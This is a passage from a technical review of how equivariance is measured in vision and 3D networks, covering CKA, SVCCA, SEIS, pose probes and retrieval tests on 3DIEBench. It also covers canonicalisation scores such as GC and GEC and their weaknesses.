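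W = min over rotations R of ‖RF − F_g‖.

R is computed from the singular value decomposition F_gFᵀ = UΣVᵀ as R = UVᵀ, with one sign flipped if UVᵀ is a reflection. W is 0 only if the same rotation maps the features of every image in the set to their new values.

Gupta and colleagues trained the networks with a method called CARE, which encourages the dot product between the features of two images to stay the same when both images undergo the same change. They prove that if this holds for all images, each change has a single orthogonal matrix that describes its effect on the features of every image. This follows because dot products fix the arrangement of a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection of the whole set. They also prove that the matrices compose in the same way as the changes.

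The second result depends on testing the features in every starting pose. The previous section described an encoder whose features point at 0°, 30°, 180° and 200° when the triangle is at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If all the test triangles start at 0° and differ only in size, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes error is 0 for both a 90° and a 180° turn, even though applying the 90° map twice doesn't give the 180° map. If one triangle is tested from all four starting poses instead, CKA for the 90° turn falls to 0.10. A dataset of upright photographs also covers only one starting orientation, so a tester should rotate the original images too.

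On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, CARE had lower average and worst-case Procrustes errors than SimCLR, a standard method that trains for invariance. The comparison used 20 randomly chosen changes of the kind used in training, such as crops, blurring and colour shifts, so it shows little about three-dimensional pose.

Invariant features also have a Procrustes error of 0, since the best rotation is then no rotation at all. To rule this out, Gupta and colleagues compare how much the distances between images change with how far the features move:

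γ = mean of [(d_after² − d_before²)² / (s_x² + s_y²)²].

Here d_before and d_after are the distances between the features of two images x and y, and s_x and s_y are how far those features move. For the encoder with uneven directions, with unit-length features and triangles that start at 0° and 90°, a 90° turn changes d² from 0.27 to 3.73. The movements s² are also 0.27 and 3.73, so γ is 0.75 for this pair. For m, γ is 0. Because γ is undefined for exactly invariant features, CARE's low γ shows that its features are not exactly invariant.

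### SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any invertible linear map. It finds one weighted sum of the features in X and one in Y that are as strongly correlated as possible, then further pairs that are each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation across pairs. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which the features vary least, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.

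This makes SVCCA more tolerant than CKA of stretched features, but only when the stretch is moderate. When the encoder doubles the horizontal part of m, SVCCA keeps both parts and scores 1. When the encoder multiplies the horizontal part by ten, that part explains 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the vertical part. A quarter turn moves information between the two parts, so the features SVCCA keeps before and after the turn are uncorrelated and the score is 0.

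Schlesinger and colleagues found that SVCCA gave a perfect score to a version of the Laplacian whose output was unevenly stretched. It gave 0.26 to a version whose outputs were randomly relabelled, which loses no information, and a higher score, 0.50, to a version that lost information because distinct outputs were merged. SVCCA's correlations are also biased upwards when the number of features approaches the number of inputs.

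### SEIS: separating equivariance from invariance

All the scores so far can be perfect for both invariant and moving features. *SEIS* adapts SVCCA to produce separate scores for the two. It does this by treating positions in a feature map, instead of channels, as the features:

1. Run a layer on b images and on their transformed versions. If the layer has c channels and its maps are h × w, each result has b × c × h × w values.
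2. Reshape each result into a matrix with one row for each of the h × w positions and one column for each combination of image and channel. With 100 images, 64 channels and 8 × 8 maps, the matrix has 64 rows and 6,400 columns. Call the two matrices A and A′.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keep the leading directions that explain 99% of the variance. These form two bases, U and U′. The reduced data are UᵀA and U′ᵀA′.
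4. Use CCA to find pairs of weight vectors, w_i and v_i, that make w_iᵀUᵀA and v_iᵀU′ᵀA′ as strongly correlated as possible. Call the correlations r_i.

The equivariance score is the average of the r_i. A high value means that a linear map can largely recover the information at one set of positions from another. The invariance score is

S_inv = average of r_i |w_i · v_i| / (‖w_i‖ ‖v_i‖).

The second factor is meant to be high only if the matching patterns occupy the same positions before and after the transformation.

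This formula has a flaw as printed. The vectors w_i and v_i contain coordinates in different bases, U and U′, which step 3 computes separately. Their dot product is undefined if the bases differ in size, and can be misleading if they don't. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with a strong signal on the left and a weak, unrelated one on the right, and a transformation swaps the signals and adds a little noise. The strong signal is the first direction in both bases, so w₁ and v₁ are both approximately (1, 0), and the formula gives a cosine of 1 even though one vector refers to the left position and the other to the right.

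The correct comparison is between Uw_i and U′v_i, both of which are weights for the original positions. In the example, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0. *SEIS* tested its scores by directly rotating, shifting and scaling feature maps from a layer run on handwritten digits. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply, as it should. The software may therefore convert the vectors back to positions before comparing them. If it doesn't, the invariance scores partly depend on arbitrary choices of basis, including the signs of the singular vectors.

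### Results by depth, training and task

*SEIS* applied the scores to an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The test transformations combined rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% of the image and scale changes of up to 10%. Equivariance fell from about 0.9 in the early layers to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the deepest, while invariance rose from about 0.1 to 0.3. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

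The paper reports the invariance of the deepest layer without augmentation as 0.34 in its description of training but as 0.28 in its comparison with augmented training. The augmented network scored 0.41, so the improvement was either 0.07 or 0.13. Given this discrepancy, differences of a few hundredths between other layers or models deserve little weight.

The random transformations also affect the scores. If each image gets its own rotation, shift and scaling, as the description suggests, no single linear map can relate all the original features to the transformed ones, so even an exactly equivariant layer would score below 1. Applying the same transformation to every image in a measurement, then averaging the scores across transformations, would avoid this.

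In a second experiment, the team trained networks to classify photographs, to outline the objects in them, or to do both. At the end of the shared encoder, the network trained on both tasks had the highest equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22), and the classifier had the lowest. The paper attributes this to the classifier's final pooling step, which averages over positions and so removes any penalty for features in the wrong place. Giving classification less weight during joint training lowered both scores. These results are evidence against a strict trade-off between equivariance and invariance, though the concern about the formula applies here too.

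Removing, shuffling or randomising the positional encoding of a trained vision transformer lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47 but hardly changed its invariance. The transformer wasn't retrained after these changes, so the drop may be partly due to general disruption from unfamiliar inputs.

### Testing the metrics on known cases

The result can depend on the metric. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) notes that CCA, CKA and similar measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. A fairer way to judge metrics is to test them on networks whose correct score is known.

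Schlesinger and colleagues did this with four networks for planar point clouds, one of which was exactly equivariant to rotation. In every column, lower values mean greater equivariance.

| Network | LEE, divided by feature length | LieGG symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
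| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network last because the test assumed invariance and so counted a regular rotation of the features as an error. The weighted sum m would also score exactly 1. The untrained network comes first because of near-collapse, with its output responding over 700 times less to changes in the input than the other networks' outputs did. The original LEE of Gruver and colleagues doesn't divide by feature length, so only the wrong assumption of invariance would affect it. CKA avoids the effect of near-collapse by subtracting the average features, which removes the constant part.

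LieGG ranks these networks correctly. CKA also copes with the rotating vector outputs that LieGG misjudges: 1 − CKA was 0 for them.

SEIS failed on changes that mix channels. Each of its observations pairs a channel's original map with the same channel's map after the transformation, so the two maps no longer match if a rotation moves responses between channels. Schlesinger and colleagues applied the true latent action of a steerable network, which mixes channels without losing information, and the SEIS scores wrongly indicated that the information had been destroyed. The scores were correct when the action only moved values between positions. SEIS also can't score point clouds or pooled features, which have no grid of positions.

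In another test, they rotated images in half-degree steps and measured 1 − CKA for steerable networks with different built-in symmetries. Apart from small resampling errors, it fell to zero at exactly the angles in each network's symmetry group. Between those angles, it rose to 0.04 for a network with 16 built-in rotations and to 0.51 for one with none.

These comparisons favour CKA partly because the exactly equivariant networks all had orthogonal latent actions, for which CKA gives a perfect score. A network with an unevenly stretched latent space would have favoured SVCCA or a fitted linear map. Invariant features get a perfect score from NMI, CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes error and the SEIS equivariance score, so a tester should report the normalised invariance error alongside any of these measures.

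| Metric | What it assumes | What it misses or misreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEE | A latent action chosen in advance | Any other action; near-collapse, if divided by feature length |
| LieGG | An invariant output | Outputs that change by a regular rule |
| Fitted linear map | A linear rule and enough images to fit it | Nonlinear rules; maps that fail to compose, unless tested separately |
| Procrustes error | A rotation of the feature space | Stretched or nonlinear latent actions |
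| SVCCA | A linear rule among the features that vary most | Rules that involve discarded directions; chance matches when inputs are few |
| Linear CKA | An orthogonal rule, up to overall scale | Stretched or relabelled features; damage to features with little variance, including aliasing |
| NMI | Few distinct feature values, but no particular form of rule | Whether the rule is simple; any difference from chance when nearly every value is unique |
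| SEIS equivariance score | A linear rule that moves values between positions | Rules that mix channels |

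## Predicting pose and retrieving by pose

Features that carry no information about pose can still get perfect values on most of the similarity scores in the previous section. Two other tests avoid this problem. A pose probe predicts the rotation between two views of an object from their features. A retrieval test uses a predictor to transform the features of one view according to a given rotation, then checks whether the result is close to the features of the correct view. Both tests keep the encoder's weights fixed.

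### The pose probe

Garrido and colleagues use a probe with three layers. Its input is the features of two views of the same object, joined into one list, and its output is the rotation between them. They write the rotation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. For a turn by θ about an axis with unit vector n, the quaternion is

q = (cos(θ/2), n sin(θ/2)).

The score is R², which compares the probe's predictions q̂ with always guessing the average q̄:

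R² = 1 − Σ‖q − q̂‖² / Σ‖q − q̄‖².

Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

A probe that predicts the rotation between two views has to be nonlinear, even if the encoder is perfectly equivariant. For the weighted sum m from the earlier sections, the rotation between views with features m₁ and m₂ is m₂/m₁. A linear probe can only add up multiples of its inputs, so it can't compute this ratio. Its best R² is 0 if the starting poses cover the full circle evenly.

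### Moving the features and finding the nearest neighbour

The retrieval test needs a predictor that takes a feature vector and a rotation and outputs new features. Usually this predictor comes from the encoder's own training. The test has three steps:

1. Choose two views of an object, a source and a target.
2. Apply the predictor to the source's features, using the rotation that leads to the target.
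3. Rank the candidate views by how close their features are to the prediction.

Three scores summarise the result. The hit rate at k (H@k) is the share of trials in which the target is among the k nearest candidates. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank. If the target comes 1st, 2nd and 10th in three trials, H@1 is 0.33, H@5 is 0.67 and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. For these two scores, Garrido and colleagues rank only views of the same object, so a view of another object in the right pose doesn't count as a mistake.

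The prediction retrieval error (PRE) measures how wrong the pose of the nearest neighbour is. If q₁ is the neighbour's orientation and q₂ the target's, the error is

d = 1 − (q₁·q₂)²,

and PRE is the average of d. The dot product of two quaternions is cos(θ/2) or −cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the orientations, so d = sin²(θ/2). An error of 90° gives 0.5 and an error of 180° gives 1. The square matters because q and −q describe the same rotation.

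Converting a PRE back to an angle makes it easier to picture, but the result isn't the average angular error. For example, a PRE of 0.29 corresponds to 65°, but a predictor that is exactly right 71% of the time and 180° off otherwise would have the same PRE.

### 3DIEBench and SIE

Garrido and colleagues built 3DIEBench because existing datasets suited either classification or tests of equivariance, but not both. It contains 50 views of each of 52,472 3D models in 55 classes. For each view, they drew three rotation angles at random, limited to between −90° and 90° because unrestricted rotations of arbitrary objects could make the task close to impossible. They also randomized the colours of the floor and the light, and moved the light so that a network couldn't predict the pose from the shadows. They held out 20% of the objects for validation.

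Their own method, SIE (Split Invariant-Equivariant), divides an encoder's 512 features into two halves. Training pushes the first half to be the same for every view of an object. For the second half, a predictor has to turn one view's features into the other's. The predictor is a matrix H(q), which a second network (a hypernetwork) calculates from the quaternion q.

Garrido and colleagues compared SIE with several other methods, all using a ResNet-18 encoder. VICReg and SimCLR train the encoder for invariance. AugSelf adds to SimCLR the task of predicting the rotation between two views. EquiMod and SEN learn a predictor, as SIE does, but don't split the features. They tested each of these two methods with its original predictor and with SIE's. For the supervised baselines, they trained a separate network with labels for each task.

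| Method | Rotation R² | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VICReg | 0.41 | 84.7% |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 86.7% |
| SimCLR + AugSelf | 0.75 | 85.1% |
| EquiMod, original predictor | 0.47 | 87.2% |
| EquiMod, SIE's predictor | 0.60 | 87.2% |
| SEN, original predictor | 0.51 | 86.9% |
| SEN, SIE's predictor | 0.60 | 86.1% |
| SIE | 0.73 | 82.9% |
| Supervised | 0.76 | 87.5% |

With their original predictors, EquiMod and SEN did no better on rotation than SimCLR, the method they build on. SIE came close to the supervised baseline but was about two percentage points less accurate than VICReg, the method it builds on. Even the supervised baseline scored far below 1, probably in part because symmetric objects look the same in several orientations.

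SIE's split kept much of the pose information out of the invariant half, but it didn't keep information about object class out of the equivariant half. A probe predicting pose scored 0.73 with the equivariant half and 0.23 with the invariant half, yet the equivariant half alone still gave a classification accuracy of 80.3%. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the network needs to know what an object is to predict how it will look after a large rotation.

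The retrieval test separated the methods more sharply. The table shows the results for validation objects, with SIE's predictor in all three methods.

| Score | SIE | EquiMod | SEN | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H@1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| H@5 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MRR | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| PRE | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| PRE as an angle | 65° | 88° | 88° | 105° |

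The chance values in the first three rows come from ranking 50 views at random. The chance PRE is the average d between two random orientations from the dataset's range. It would be 0.75 if the orientations covered all of SO(3).

Even a useless predictor can beat random guessing. One that always led to a view in the middle of the range would have a PRE of about 0.45, or 84°. EquiMod and SEN did slightly worse, at 0.48, so their scores are no evidence that their predictors work. SIE did clearly better than 0.45, but its nearest neighbour was still the wrong view 70% of the time.

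Garrido and colleagues also tried rotations outside the training range by applying SIE's predictor in 5° steps around a full circle. The retrieved views kept turning reasonably well for a table, but for a car they stopped at the largest rotation SIE could have seen in training. Either the encoder or the predictor could be responsible.

### Why the encoder and the projection head give different answers

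The probe and the retrieval test evaluate different layers. During training, methods like SimCLR pass the encoder's output, the representation, through a small network called a projection head. The loss applies to the head's output, the embedding. After training, users usually discard the head and use the representation.

A head can satisfy a demand for invariance by removing the pose itself, which leaves the encoder free to keep it. This is why a probe can recover some pose from the representations of VICReg and SimCLR. The predictors of SIE, EquiMod and SEN work on embeddings, so their retrieval scores depend on what is left after the head. Garrido and colleagues ran the probe on both layers, again with SIE's predictor in EquiMod and SEN:

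| Method | R² from representation | R² from embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VICReg | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| EquiMod | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| SEN | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| SIE | 0.73 | 0.60 |

So part of the retrieval gap between SIE and its rivals comes from the heads. In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference for AugSelf, whose R² fell from 0.75 for the representation to 0.24 for the embedding. A reported "rotation R²" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the layer.

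The embeddings of VICReg, SimCLR, SEN and EquiMod also scored 0.24. Five methods are unlikely to retain exactly the same amount of pose information, so 0.24 looks like the score for retaining none, which should be 0 by the definition above. The difference probably comes from how the software handles the four numbers of the quaternion. For random pairs of views in 3DIEBench, the first number averages about 0.53 and the others average 0. If the software measures the total variation around a single average for all four numbers, a probe that always predicts (0.53, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 − 0.716/0.929 = 0.23.

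If this is right, SIE's invariant half contains almost no recoverable pose, and VICReg's representation contains less than its score of 0.41 suggests. When the scores are rescaled so that the constant guess gets 0, VICReg's drops from 0.41 to 0.23, EquiMod's from 0.47 to 0.31, SIE's from 0.73 to 0.65 and the supervised model's from 0.76 to 0.69, but the ranking stays the same. Reporting the score of a constant guess, or of a probe trained on shuffled pairs, would remove the doubt.

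The choice of layer also matters when training imposes equivariance. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that applying the equivariance requirement to later layers of a vision transformer raised its equivariance scores but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet. They instead apply it to an intermediate layer, where the features still form a grid that can turn with the image.

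### Predictors that ignore the rotation

A predictor can collapse by copying its input. If the encoder's features are also invariant to rotation, the copy is always correct, and the training loss is low even though the predictor has learned nothing about rotation.

The original predictors of EquiMod and SEN allow this. Each is a single linear layer whose input is the embedding plus the four numbers of the rotation. Garrido and colleagues found that, after training, such a layer's weights for the rotation were zero and the rest were close to the identity matrix. They think this happens because invariance is easier to learn than equivariance.

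Replacing SIE's hypernetwork predictor with a linear layer lowered the rotation R² from 0.73 to 0.38. A four-layer network did no better than the linear layer, though it had about as many parameters as the hypernetwork, so parameter count doesn't explain the hypernetwork's advantage. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so it can't be used to detect this kind of collapse.

Whether a predictor collapses also depends on the transformation. When Garrido and colleagues trained EquiMod on both rotation and colour with its original predictor, a probe recovered colour with an R² of 0.91, but the R² for rotation was still only 0.49.

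SIE's hypernetwork is linear and has no constant term, so H(q) can't be the same matrix for every rotation. But H(q) could still be cos(θ/2) times the identity, which only changes the length of the features, so Garrido and colleagues go too far when they say that this design makes collapse to invariance impossible. A squared-distance loss, like SIE's, penalises the change of length, but a loss based on cosine similarity doesn't. EquiMod and SEN used cosine similarity, which may be one reason why they gained less from the hypernetwork. When Garrido and colleagues gave EquiMod the VICReg loss, which uses squared distances, its H@1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two losses differ in other ways.

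Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with ContextSSL, the method in *In-Context Symmetries*. ContextSSL gives a transformer a series of examples, each with an image before and after a transformation, and the transformer adapts its features to that transformation. Without a further constraint, the transformer became invariant and made no use of the examples. They fixed this by training an additional network to predict the transformation's parameters, which forces the features to retain them.

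The retrieval test easily detects a collapsed predictor, because copying the source's features retrieves views like the source and the scores fall to chance. Konstantinou and colleagues got H@1 = 0.02, H@5 = 0.10, MRR = 0.09 and PRE = 0.61 for both EquiMod and SEN. Garrido and colleagues report better scores, presumably because Konstantinou and colleagues used the original predictors. The pose probe does not detect the collapse, since the R² from the representation was still about 0.5 for the same two models.

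### Recoverable pose without a latent action

AugSelf shows most clearly that a high R² isn't evidence of equivariance. It scores 0.75, almost as high as the supervised baseline, but it trains on nearly the same task as the probe and never learns to map one view's features to another's. Garrido and colleagues therefore don't count it as equivariant.

A flexible probe can also extract pose that the encoder hasn't made explicit. If an encoder output the image's pixels unchanged, a small probe would do badly, but a large enough one would amount to the supervised baseline and reach an R² of about 0.76. That score would measure the probe's ability to work out pose from pixels. Comparing probes of several sizes and running the same probe on an untrained encoder both help separate the probe's contribution from the encoder's.

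Wang and colleagues rotated photographs in the plane by up to 45° and used a probe to predict the angle from the representations of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and iBOT. DINOv2, which they trained themselves, scored 0.774, and iBOT scored 0.238. These scores aren't comparable with those on 3DIEBench, because rotating a photograph in the plane doesn't bring hidden sides of an object into view.

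Wang and colleagues then added a training task in which the network uses the features of two views to reconstruct the image at angles in between. For a 30° rotation, it reconstructs the image at 10° and 20°. The R² rose to 0.840 for DINOv2 and 0.937 for iBOT. The task makes the network keep information about the rotation, but they deliberately don't constrain how the features change. They call their goal "equivariance-coherence" and argue that later tasks depend on whether the features contain the necessary information. That is reasonable for a user who only wants to estimate the angle, but the improvement doesn't show that a simple latent action exists.

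Plachouras and colleagues separate these questions with two equivariance tasks. One predicts the transformation's parameters, as the probe above does, and the other uses the parameters to predict the transformed features. In *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran both tasks on networks trained on STL10, a set of small photographs. The transformations were standard image augmentations, not changes in 3D pose. Their own method, STAR, is shown here in its stronger version.

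| Method | Predicting parameters (squared error, lower is better) | Predicting features (cosine similarity, higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAR | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| AugSelf | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| EquiMod | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| CARE | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| SimCLR | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The methods rank differently on the two tasks. CARE, which trains features to rotate when an image changes, ranks second at predicting features but second to last at predicting parameters. AugSelf predicts parameters much better than CARE, as its training would suggest. The cosine similarities don't measure how far the features move, so a method can also score well because its features hardly change.

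ContextSSL shows the same gap on 3DIEBench. Increasing the number of examples from 0 to 126 raised its rotation R² only from 0.734 to 0.744, but raised its H@1 from 0.108 to 0.292. The examples barely changed how well pose could be recovered from the features, while improving the model's ability to predict where a rotation would move them.

### When nearest neighbours ignore pose

The retrieval test can fail in the opposite direction by giving a low score to features that follow an exact rule. The nearest neighbour depends on every feature, and pose may account for only a small part of the distance between two views.

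Suppose an encoder outputs the colour of the light, c, and a small code for the pose, 0.1e^{iα}. Rotating the object by θ multiplies the pose code by e^{iθ} and leaves c unchanged, so the encoder is exactly equivariant. Suppose also that the target view has the correct pose but a light colour that differs from the source's by 1. The predictor is given only the rotation, so it keeps the source's colour, and its prediction is a distance of 1 from the target. Another view of the object has the source's colour but is 180° away from the correct pose. This view is only 0.2 from the prediction, so it is retrieved instead of the target. The retrieval error is then the largest possible, even though a probe could recover the rotation perfectly by scaling up the pose code.

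This could easily happen on 3DIEBench, where the colours of the light and floor change at random between views. SIE's representation contains little information about these colours (R² = 0.07), which should help its retrieval scores. SEN's contains more (0.24 with SIE's predictor). PRE also searches other objects, so differences between objects can also outweigh pose.

Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval scores may not capture pose well if it contributes less to the length of the embeddings than invariant information does. SIE has an advantage here because its test uses only the equivariant half of the embedding. Its higher scores show that the split makes pose easier to access, but they don't prove that EquiMod and SEN have no usable latent action. One way to check is to use training objects to fit a linear transformation that brings out the pose-dependent features, then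 repeat the retrieval on new objects.

### Later results on 3DIEBench

EquiCaps, the method of Konstantinou and colleagues, removes the learned predictor, which could learn to ignore the rotation. Its projection head is a capsule network, made up of units called capsules that each output the probability that some entity is present and a 4 × 4 matrix for the entity's pose. To rotate the features, EquiCaps multiplies each pose matrix by the 4 × 4 matrix of the rotation, so the latent action is fixed in advance.

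A fixed action doesn't rule out every trivial solution. The 4 × 4 matrix of a pure rotation leaves the last column of a pose matrix unchanged, so a network could put all its nonzero values in that column. EquiCaps discourages this with a loss term that requires every output to vary.

In the table, CapsIE is an earlier capsule method that still uses a learned predictor. The retrieval scores are for validation objects.

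| Method | Rotation R² | MRR | H@1 | PRE | PRE as an angle | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIE | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 65° | 82.9% |
| ContextSSL | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.29 | – | – | 80.4% |
| CapsIE | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 55° | 79.1% |
| EquiCaps | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 50° | 83.2% |

EquiCaps also slightly exceeded the supervised baseline, which scored 0.77 in the same experiments. Its projection head lost little pose information, and the embedding had an R² of 0.73.

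Konstantinou and colleagues then made the task harder with 3DIEBench-T, a version in which objects also shift position. When trained on both rotation and translation, SIE reached an H@1 of only 0.05, compared with 0.41 for EquiCaps. SIE's success on the original benchmark therefore depended on rotation being the only change of pose. CapsIE did better than EquiCaps on rotation PRE, however (0.31 against 0.35, where lower is better).

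In *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025), a network encodes several views of an object in turn, along with the rotations between them. A transformer combines these into one summary, from which the network predicts the features of the next view. The features of single views become sensitive to rotation and the summary becomes largely invariant, although no term in the loss enforces this division. Removing the rotation information lowered the R² from 0.71 to 0.29.

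seq-JEPA reached a classification accuracy of 87.4%, about the same as the supervised baseline of Garrido and colleagues. But it saw five views of each object, and the other methods saw one. When both training and testing used a single view before the prediction, its accuracy was 84.1% and its R² was 0.65.

seq-JEPA's R² of 0.71 is lower than EquiCaps's 0.78, but Ghaemi and colleagues also report lower scores for the older methods than Garrido and colleagues do: 0.35 for SimCLR, 0.32 for EquiMod, 0.20 for VICReg and 0.58 for SIE. They used smaller images and half as many passes through the training data, and they may also have calculated R² differently. Rescaling the original scores so that a constant guess gets 0, as above, gives 0.35 for SimCLR and 0.31 for EquiMod, almost exactly their results. On that scale, EquiCaps would also score 0.71. The comparison table in *seq-JEPA* lists ContextSSL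 at 0.74, but that score comes from ContextSSL's own evaluation protocol and may not be on the same scale as the others.

EquiCaps therefore has the best retrieval scores of these methods and the highest published R², though seq-JEPA may match it on R². Both results date from 2025, so newer methods may score higher. Even with EquiCaps, the nearest neighbour is the wrong view in about half of trials.

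## Aligning objects to a canonical pose

Canonicalisation works on one object at a time, whereas the pose probe and the retrieval test work on pairs of views. A network estimates the object's orientation, and undoing that orientation should always bring the object to the same reference orientation, its canonical pose. This produces an invariant shape and an equivariant estimated pose.

### A frame that turns with the object

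The network's estimate is a frame E(x), a rotation that turns with the object, so that E(gx) = gE(x). Its inverse, C(x) = E(x)⁻¹, is the canonicalising rotation, and the canonical shape is xᶜ = C(x)x. If the input turns by g, the two rotations cancel:

(gx)ᶜ = E(gx)⁻¹gx = E(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = xᶜ.

In the plane, the weighted sum m provides such a frame. The triangle from the earlier sections has m = 1.17e^{iθ} after a turn by θ, so E = m/|m| = e^{iθ}. Dividing every point by E gives the triangle that points right, for any θ. Multiplying this canonical shape by E restores the original, so no information is lost. Subtracting the average of the points removes position as well, as long as the whole object is visible.

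The reference orientation is a convention. A canonicaliser that turned every chair to face 30° to the left would work just as well as one that turned them all to face forwards. But it must bring each chair to the same pose every time, and different chairs to matching poses.

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. In the plane, this is equivalent to the doubled-angle code, because the angle of Σp² is twice the angle of the long axis. For the triangle, Σp² is 4 whether it points right or left, so PCA finds the triangle's axis but doesn't determine which end is the front. In three dimensions, four rotations fit the same three axes.

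### Learning a frame without labels

*ConDor* (Sajnani, Poulenard et al., 2022) trains a network on point clouds in random orientations, with no examples of correct alignment. The network's layers are equivariant by design. It computes the canonical shape from dot products between equivariant features and the input points. Rotating the input leaves these dot products unchanged, so the canonical shape stays the same. The network also outputs a frame E, and training minimises the average distance between each input point xᵢ and its reconstruction E xᵢᶜ, where xᵢᶜ is the corresponding point in the canonical shape. The loss doesn't compare different chairs with each other, so they end up aligned only if the network responds to them in similar ways.

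CaFi-Net, the system in *Canonical Fields* (Agaram, Dewan and colleagues, 2022), adds a comparison between objects. It works on neural radiance fields, networks that store the density and colour of a scene at every point. During training, it canonicalises two different objects of the same category and penalises the distance between the results.

Two earlier systems learn equivariance from examples rather than building it fully into the architecture. Canonical Capsules is an autoencoder that divides an object into parts and trains on pairs of rotated copies. Compass uses a spherical convolutional network, which is only approximately equivariant. *Shape-Pose Disentanglement using SE(3)-equivariant Vector Neurons* (Katzir, Lischinski and Cohen-Or, 2022) instead uses an encoder built to be equivariant to both rotations and translations, so training only has to make the canonical pose consistent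 across different objects.

### Scoring canonicalisation by overlap

Sajnani and colleagues proposed three scores based on the Chamfer distance (CD). CD combines the average distance from each point of one shape to the nearest point of the other with the same average taken in the other direction. Papers differ in whether they add or average the two directions and whether they square the distances, so their scores are often not comparable. The examples below average the two directions and do not square the distances.

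- **Instance-level consistency (IC)** is the mean of CD((gx)ᶜ, xᶜ) over objects x and 120 random rotations g. It tests whether the same object always reaches the same pose.
- **Category-level consistency (CC)** is the mean of CD(xᵢᶜ, xⱼᶜ) over pairs of different objects in a category.
- **Ground-truth consistency (GC)** is the mean of CD(C(xⱼ)xᵢ, C(xₖ)xᵢ) over triples of objects that people have already aligned by hand. It applies the rotations predicted for xⱼ and xₖ to a third object, xᵢ. If the canonicaliser treats xⱼ and xₖ alike, the two copies of xᵢ coincide.

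Lower is better for all three. The table shows averages over 13 categories of ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, with a separately trained network for each category.

| Method | IC | CC | GC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-made alignment | – | 0.1108 | – |
| PCA | 0.0535 | 0.1026 | 0.0810 |
| Canonical Capsules | 0.0698 | 0.1262 | 0.0870 |
| Compass | 0.0703 | 0.1325 | 0.1275 |
| ConDor | 0.0308 | 0.1006 | 0.0723 |

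Both PCA and ConDor beat the human-made alignment on CC. This is possible because CC rewards overlap, whether or not matching parts coincide. Suppose one desk is wide and shallow, with corners at ±2±i, and another is narrow and deep, with corners at ±1±2i. Both have drawers at the front. When the drawers face the same way, each corner is 1.41 from the nearest corner of the other desk, so CD is 1.41. Turning one desk by 90° makes the corners coincide and lowers CD to 0, but the drawers then face different ways. PCA makes this mistake because it lines up the long axes. CC also can't reach 0 when the objects differ in shape, so the score of the human-made alignment is a useful reference but not a lower limit.

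PCA's confusion of front and back raises IC instead. The flipped and unflipped canonical shapes are 1.41 apart, so flipping the triangle half the time gives an IC of 0.71. ConDor's IC would be 0 if it were exactly equivariant, but it isn't 0 either, probably because its network evaluates nonlinearities at a finite set of directions, which makes the equivariance only approximate.

### A perfect score for doing nothing

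Suppose a canonicaliser ignores its input and always returns the same rotation, C₀. Then C(xⱼ) = C(xₖ) = C₀, and every term of GC is

CD(C₀xᵢ, C₀xᵢ) = 0.

So the canonicaliser gets a perfect score without having aligned anything. The human-made alignment of the test set has done all the work. Agaram and colleagues noticed the problem for the identity rotation and proposed a variant, ground-truth equivariance consistency (GEC). It turns the two reference objects by random rotations R₁ and R₂ before the network processes them:

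GEC = mean of CD(C(R₁xᵢ)R₁xₖ, C(R₂xⱼ)R₂xₖ).

For the constant canonicaliser, each term becomes CD(C₀R₁xₖ, C₀R₂xₖ), which compares one object in two random orientations. This distance is well above 0 unless the object looks much the same from all sides. For an exactly equivariant canonicaliser, C(R₁xᵢ) = C(xᵢ)R₁⁻¹, so the random rotations cancel and GEC equals GC. The new score therefore differs from GC only in penalising failures of equivariance.

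The flaw in GC may have affected published results. In the ConDor comparison, Canonical Capsules had the worst IC of any method for cabinets (0.157) and speakers (0.154) but the best GC for both (0.069 and 0.074). Sajnani and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the difference between geometric similarity and human ideas of orientation. But a network that isn't equivariant by design could also produce this pattern by returning nearly the same rotation for every aligned input. In tests by Agaram and colleagues, which used GEC and noisier training data, Canonical Capsules no longer led in either category.

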